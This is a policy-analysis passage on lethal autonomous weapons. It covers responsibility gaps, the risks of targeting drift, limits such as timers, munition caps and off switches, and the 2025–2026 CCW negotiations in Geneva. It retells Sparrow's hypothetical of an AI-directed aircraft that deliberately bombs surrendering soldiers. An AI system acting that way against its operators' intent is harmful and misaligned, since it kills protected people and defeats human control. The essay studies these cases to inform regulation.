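Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, accuses critics of these weapons of a double standard. Self-driving cars can also malfunction, be hacked or kill innocent people. City traffic is full of unwritten rules and surprises, and he doubts that driving through it is easier for software than telling uniformed fighters from civilians. Yet philosophers tend to ask who is responsible when a car kills someone, while many of them want to ban autonomous weapons.

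He argues that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones, so a fault would probably endanger only combatants. The strike near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia suggests otherwise, if the Ukrainian account of it is correct. He also argues that everyone in a war has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and civilians, but guerrillas who dress as civilians plainly benefit from blurring it.

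The charge still has some force against anyone who would ban a weapon merely because it might malfunction. But critics who ask that armies be able to withdraw a drifting weapon are asking for the kind of control people already expect to keep over self-driving cars. In October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three weeks later California suspended the permits of the taxi's operator, Cruise, which then took its whole driverless fleet off the road.

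Purves, Jenkins and Strawser tried to find an objection that applies only to weapons. As Dombrovszki reports, they imagined a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but never treats harm to another person as a reason to hold back. They argued that anyone who would hesitate to send him into battle should also hesitate to use autonomous weapons, since a machine can't act for moral reasons either. Dombrovszki answers that self-driving cars may also have to make choices about life and death. But a car's makers hope such a choice will never arise, whereas an army releases a weapon in order to attack.

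### Who is to blame

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products but cannot foresee what an unpredictable machine will do. In his view, society must then either ban the machine or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

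Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. In his example, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for something neither could control, and senseless to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for killing them.

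Sparrow's example assumes a machine that forms and revises its own reasons for acting, which is far more than targeting drift requires. He later acknowledged that the argument probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy, and that some of the weapons then in development seemed likely to have no agency.

When a weapon merely drifts, a natural reply is that the person who deployed it was reckless. Leveringhaus points out that commanders may not know what the weapon will do at a given moment, but they know it is likely to behave in ways they haven't foreseen. If they release it among civilians anyway, they have chosen to impose that risk. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues similarly that we can blame the commander if the weapon kills the wrong person, because he could have left it switched off and could foresee that it might make errors.

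The 2025 reply is a little hasty, because blame also depends on whether the risk was reasonable. Almost any weapon can fail, and we don't blame a gunner for every shell with a hidden defect.

Suppose an officer releases gas towards a barracks in a doubtful wind, and it drifts into a village and kills people there. He could not control the wind and did not know that it would turn, but nobody would say that the wind had created a responsibility gap. We would ask what he knew about the weather, whether he could have waited, and how important the target was. We can ask much the same of an officer who releases an autonomous weapon that she knows may stray, including whether anyone had tested it in a similar town and whether she could have set it to stop searching after an hour.

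The two officers differ in what they can find out for themselves. At Loos, men in the trenches could tell that the wind was wrong. The officer with the autonomous weapon depends on test results from engineers she may never have met, and she may not know that a recent update has changed the software. If the engineers gave her false assurances, much of the blame belongs to them. That blame may be difficult to divide among dozens of people, but the same problem already arises with aircraft and medicines.

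*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a harder case, in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures and the weapon still carries out an indiscriminate attack. If they took reasonable care, and the target justified the remaining risk, then probably nobody is to blame. But the same is true when an undetectable flaw makes an ordinary bomb veer into a house. We call that an accident, and we don't condemn all bombs because of it. The argument from responsibility therefore seems to add little to the objection that drifting weapons impose unreasonable risks.

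The victims may still deserve compensation, and a state can pay it without finding a guilty individual. Leveringhaus notes that when Robert Bales, an American soldier, left his base without permission and murdered Afghan civilians, the United States compensated families even though no one had ordered the killings.

Legal guilt may be harder to prove than moral guilt. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be responsible for their forces' crimes if they should have known about them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about cyber operations, casts doubt on whether this rule covers a system that acts at machine speed, because the commander may get no warning before the harm occurs. The commander can also deny knowing what the system would do because of the delay between authorising an attack and its execution, a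 delay that is absent when an officer uses gas.

Blame is also only part of what people want from responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on robot swarms in disaster relief, distinguishes several gaps: nobody may be to blame, nobody may be able to explain the decision, officials may never explain it to the public, or nobody may be sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent the harm. If a weapon drifts for a week without anyone noticing, convicting the commander afterwards does nothing for the people it struck during that week.

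The same paper warns about the "moral crumple zone", Elish's (2019) term for the operator who takes the blame for a wider organisation's failures because he was nearest to the machine. That could easily happen to a junior officer who activated a weapon that generals had bought and engineers had tested badly.

### The moral gambit

In a separate paper, Taddeo and Blanchard propose a way to close the responsibility gap. They think it would be unfair to impose responsibility on people for things nobody could foresee. Those who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon should instead accept that responsibility voluntarily and in advance, knowing that the weapon may do something unexpected. They call this a *moral gambit*, because these people hope nothing will go wrong but agree to take the blame if it does. Armies would have to help them understand the weapon, audit its use and provide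 redress for mistakes.

They allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, such as those that disable equipment, so their proposal doesn't justify the weapons Sparrow was worried about.

Accepting responsibility can create obligations. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend defaults, even though she has done nothing wrong. Guilt doesn't seem to work this way. Suppose the gas officer signs a statement accepting responsibility for wherever the wind takes the gas. He is just as guilty as an officer who takes the same risk without signing. The villagers, whose lives are at stake, have not agreed to the gamble. His signature is still useful, because it gives one named person a strong reason to check the forecast.

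That reason is only as strong as the penalty behind it. Chomanski (2023) doubts in *A Moral Bind?* that armies would hold anyone to account when the gambit failed. He cites an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake but punished nobody, even though there was no doubt that people had chosen the target. An army that punishes nobody in such a case is even less likely to punish an officer who can truthfully say that the weapon's targeting changed after she released it.

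## Limits that could restore control

An army can reduce the harm an autonomous weapon does by restricting in advance how long and where it searches, what it attacks, and how many times it attacks. The army can also freeze the weapon's software, test the weapon again when conditions change, and keep a way to switch it off. Each of these limits addresses only some of the ways an army can lose control of the weapon.

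### Two hundred civilians an hour

Suppose an armed drone examines 200 different civilians an hour and wrongly flags 2% of them as fighters. On average it wrongly flags 4 people an hour, which comes to 2 in a half-hour mission and 96 in a day. If it carries 10 munitions and uses one on each person it flags, it can't strike more than 10 times, however long it flies.

A time limit lowers the average number of wrongful identifications without setting a maximum. If the errors are independent, about one half-hour mission in 20 will still produce five or more. The average for a mission of that length would also rise from 2 to 10 if snow raised the error rate to 10%. The munitions load would still cap strikes at 10, even if nobody had noticed the change. A cap on strikes is therefore a good safeguard against targeting drift, which makes old error rates unreliable.

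The cap limits the number of strikes, but one munition can kill a whole family in a car. It also applies to each drone separately, so a hundred drones with 10 munitions each could strike 1,000 times. The cap doesn't improve the choice of victims either. If a drone flags four fighters and four civilians an hour, it will use up its 10 munitions in about 75 minutes, on five fighters and five civilians on average.

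Short missions also let people check what the drone did before they send it out again. If an army flew 48 half-hour missions in a row without checking, the drone would still make 96 wrongful identifications a day. If reviewers instead watched the recordings after each mission and had a 50% chance of spotting the fault each time, they would ground the drone after an average of two missions and about four wrongful identifications. Reviews work less well with one-way drones, which usually destroy their own recordings.

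A time limit also reduces the risk that conditions around the target will change during the mission. In the earlier example of the barracks, a half-hour mission would have ended before the residents came out. The military drawback is that an enemy who learns the limit can stay under cover until the drone leaves.

### Where the weapon searches and what it attacks

A limit on area deals with harm that spreads. It keeps the weapon in a place its user could study beforehand, but civilians can still walk in. It also depends on accurate navigation, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals. If a drone's backup navigation erred by 2% of the distance flown, the drone could be a kilometre off course after 50 kilometres, so its user would have to draw the boundary at least a kilometre short of the nearest village.

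Restricting the types of target addresses whom the weapon strikes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends allowing autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other things become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon with the bus on its target list might strike it after the soldiers had got off.

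A drone that attacked only tanks would not need to assess the 200 civilians. It could still mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank, and even correctly identifying a tank might not justify attacking it. Some towns in eastern Europe display old Soviet tanks as war memorials, and software that recognises tanks by their shape would probably flag them. The restriction would also greatly limit what armies could attack, since many of the soldiers they want to target are on foot.

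### When the radio link fails

An off switch lets operators call off a drone's attack, but only while the signal gets through. Designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do if it loses contact. If it keeps attacking, nobody can stop it, even if a convoy of refugees has just entered the area. If it returns to base or shuts down, the enemy can defeat it by jamming alone. Armies therefore have a strong incentive to let it keep attacking, and a rule that only requires an off switch doesn't prevent this.

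A better arrangement is to make permission to attack expire. The drone stays armed only while it receives a regular signal, or until a timer runs out. The American nuclear bombers mentioned earlier worked on the same principle, since their crews had to turn back unless ordered to continue. This protects civilians when the link fails, but not when the link works and the operator hasn't noticed a problem.

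Timers can fail. If 1,000 drones each have a 99% chance of shutting down on time, about 10 will stay active. About one would stay active if the drones met the standard for scattered mines, which is one failure in a thousand. A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons than the timer does. If a timer and a radio receiver each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both would fail in about one mission in 10,000. If a single damaged circuit board can disable both, they may fail together in nearly one mission in 100.

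Even a successful shutdown leaves some danger. A drone that lands and switches itself off still contains explosives, which a child may find, and one that blows itself up may injure people below.

### Frozen software and new tests

Freezing a weapon's software stops it from learning the wrong behavior after deployment, but the army will still want to send updates and needs to test those too.

A weapon also needs new tests when its surroundings change. If it examines 150 different civilians in the snow without flagging any, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 2%, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to test it on about 3,000 civilians with no errors. Collecting that many suitable pictures from a city under enemy control could take longer than the snow lasts.

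At the barracks, the army needed to know who was still in the streets, and a new test would not have helped. The army could decide in advance that its authorisation will lapse if certain things happen, such as the front line moving or residents returning, but somebody would still have to watch for them.

### The draft of December 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose protocols include the rules on mines. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers nearly all the limits above, though governments had agreed to it only provisionally.

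Its most relevant ban is on using weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This goes a little further than the clause on uncontrollable effects in Additional Protocol I, which doesn't mention anticipating them. On the natural reading, a user must be able to both anticipate and limit the effects, so a drone that stayed inside a small area but picked its targets unpredictably would be unlawful.

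But the draft has the same weakness as the Protocol because it refers to limits that the law requires without stating them. Suppose the user of the drone with 10 munitions knows that it will make about two wrongful identifications in half an hour and can't strike more than 10 times. The user has anticipated the number of mistakes but not who the victims will be. Governments could disagree about whether that is enough.

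The draft then says that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out on its own, and keep it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". It should be possible to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. A weapon with a self-destruct timer but no off switch would therefore satisfy that measure. The draft doesn't specify what the weapon must do when it loses contact, or set a maximum failure rate for the timer.

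States should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including by learning in real time. This rule might still let a system change how it recognises targets. A drone's parameters might be to attack military trucks in a certain valley until six o'clock. If it learned to count farm lorries as military trucks, it would strike different people even though its parameters might not have changed. A ban on changing how the weapon recognises its targets would prevent this.

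The draft covers updates better. Under the draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, and should test weapons in realistic simulations. But it does not specifically require a new test when the surroundings change and the software stays the same.

### What happened to the draft in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, stopping the clock so that it could finish that night. The following week, in den Bosch summarised what governments had agreed, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This included prohibitions and regulations, a requirement of control and human judgment, and measures on risk reduction and accountability.

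The two provisions that matter most for targeting drift probably survived in some form. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraph 32 among those that used the word "must" a few hours before the adoption. In the July draft, that paragraph contained the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. She also said that another paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. This suggests that some restriction on changing the parameters remained. Her distinction is sensible, because a drone can learn to fly around a storm without changing whom it will strike.

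Other provisions had disappeared by then. The July draft already lacked the restriction to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC complained about the omission. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, according to that day's United Nations transcript. After the adoption, Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down".

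In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair suggested leaving out the number of engagements, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to put it back. Norway accepted that a reference to the "scale" of an operation already covered the point, but it wanted concrete guidance, such as a fixed number of attacks before somebody must authorise more. A cap like this seems right for a weapon whose error rate may drift. It would need to be looser for a ship's defences, since a ship facing 30 missiles can't wait for new permission after the tenth.

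The deepest disagreement was over whether users must keep the ability to act on their judgment while a weapon operates. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which is impossible when missiles arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the requirement meant only that people must be able to exercise judgment whenever the law requires it, but added that a decision before activation would not always be enough because circumstances change.

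Pakistan's delegate distinguished between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, the ability to act. A commander might take every care in deciding to release a weapon and then have no means of restraining it. If the law demands only care, he has done his duty. This point is close to the moral argument about the surgeon who gets drunk while on call. Singapore's objection is strong for air defence, where there is no time to restrain a weapon after release, but it gives little reason to excuse the user of a drone that searches for hours.

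Israel wanted all the measures to apply only "where appropriate", and proposed banning self-modification only where it would violate humanitarian law. Its delegate pointed out that lawful updates may occur within limits people have set in advance, without anyone approving each one. But a ban on unlawful modifications adds almost nothing to existing law, and it offers no safeguard until the weapon has already changed for the worse.

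### The case for a treaty

The ICRC accepts that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that this law doesn't always require direct control over the weapon itself, but it thinks users must be able to control the weapon's effects in each attack. It wants a treaty because it thinks general rules leave too much room for weapons that make this difficult. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that, after the review conference in November, the ICRC contrasted the unpredictability of these weapons with the predictable path of a bullet.

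Besides the limit on types of objects, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the words the Ottawa Convention uses to define an anti-personnel mine. In its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, the ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. They might attack civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

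The ICRC also expects anti-personnel weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law usually allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that attacks whoever matches a profile could hardly meet that standard. This is a good reason to prevent such weapons from becoming available at all, since the limits an army sets on its own drones would not restrain anyone who captured or copied them.

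The treaty the ICRC supports would contain few fixed limits. The ICRC's delegate told the September session that the proposed measures set no maximum area or duration, and that the details would vary by weapon. A treaty without such figures would be harder to enforce than the rules on scattered mines, which specify a number of days and a failure rate for engineers to meet.

### The Russian and American case against one

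Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Russia told governments in September that it saw no convincing reason for new preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons offered large advantages in complying with humanitarian law. It also thinks each state should choose its own methods of human control. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility in the text, including over human judgment.

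There is a reasonable argument against a new treaty. If humanitarian law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit, repeating the ban adds little. A treaty that goes further and sets fixed limits may forbid some attacks that would have spared civilians. For example, a ten-minute limit on operating time might rule out a drone that would have waited until a street was empty, and leave the army to use artillery instead.

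But each government would then judge its own weapons, and others would have little means of checking. Soldiers from another country can't tell from a missile's exterior whether its software contains a time limit, and an update could remove the limit in a minute. Türkiye, which opposes a binding treaty, said before the September adoption that the text should not require states to share source code or training data. A treaty would be just as hard to verify, but it would at least give states an agreed standard to cite when a weapon went wrong.

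The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that cannot finish an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended must break it off or get further input from the operator. If learning changes how a system operates, the Pentagon must test it again.

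| | December 2025 draft | ICRC proposals | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as targets | Should keep to military objects | Ban | No ban |
| Time and area | Should limit both | A minimum requirement, without fixed figures | Must match what the commander and operator intended |
| Number of attacks | Should limit it | Restore the limit | No fixed cap |
| Learning after deployment | Should not significantly change mission parameters | Keep the draft's restriction | New tests if learning changes how the system operates |
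| If the weapon cannot keep within its limits | No specific rule | No specific rule | Must stop or get operator input |

The directive is more useful than the draft on lost communications, because it covers a drone that has strayed and can't reach its operator. The 2012 version also barred drones whose operators choose the targets from selecting targets on their own when the link failed. But the directive is internal policy, so a later administration can rewrite it without consulting other countries. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive its special senior review when the military need is urgent.

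### A mandate to "elaborate"

By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations. Anews quotes the ICRC as saying that 163 states backed that call. Stop Killer Robots reported that 156 states supported the committee's 2025 resolution. These resolutions are not binding.

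The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement that the expert group would spend two more years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on a softer word. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules, and reports that Russia's procedural objections led to several meetings being cancelled.

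The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since governments now have a mandate to draft a text but have not committed to making it binding.

### Whether a tightly limited weapon is still objectionable

Suppose an army accepts every limit. Its drone searches for half an hour, in an area without homes, using software that engineers tested there last week and have not changed since. It carries one munition, a reliable timer and a working off switch. Someone who cares only about the risk to civilians has little reason to object if no safer weapon would do the job.

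The user still has a duty to keep taking care. If, as assumed earlier, a civilian has a 1% chance of entering the area each minute, the chance that one will arrive within half an hour is about 26%, much higher than during an artillery shell's flight. Unlike the shell, though, the drone can examine the newcomer. If it wrongly flags 2% of civilians, the chance that one both arrives and gets flagged is only about 0.5%. A user who also watches the area and can call off the drone seems to have kept reasonable control.

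Limits do much less to answer the objections about respect and mercy. If the drone is looking for soldiers, Sparrow can still say that nobody has decided whether this particular man should die. O'Connell can still object that no person with a conscience is present. If the drone had found the soldier Orwell spared, a timer and a limit of one munition would not have helped him.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would meet these objections more directly, but a machine that destroys a T-72 tank also kills its crew of three. If the wrong lies in letting a machine decide who dies, it is hard to see why armour should make a difference. Soldiers have long fired at vehicles without knowing who was inside, and the Ottawa Convention allows anti-vehicle mines, but a familiar practice may still fail to respect the crew. The ICRC's distinction is easier to defend as a way of avoiding mistakes,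 because a machine is more likely to mistake a farmer with a shovel for a soldier with a rifle than to mistake anything civilian for a tank.

A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles comes closest to satisfying everyone. It doesn't target people, it operates for seconds at a time, and a sailor can switch it off. But it still depends on its software recognising missiles correctly. In 2003, a Patriot battery killed two British airmen after its software classified their aircraft as a missile, so a rule allowing it to attack only missiles would not have saved them.
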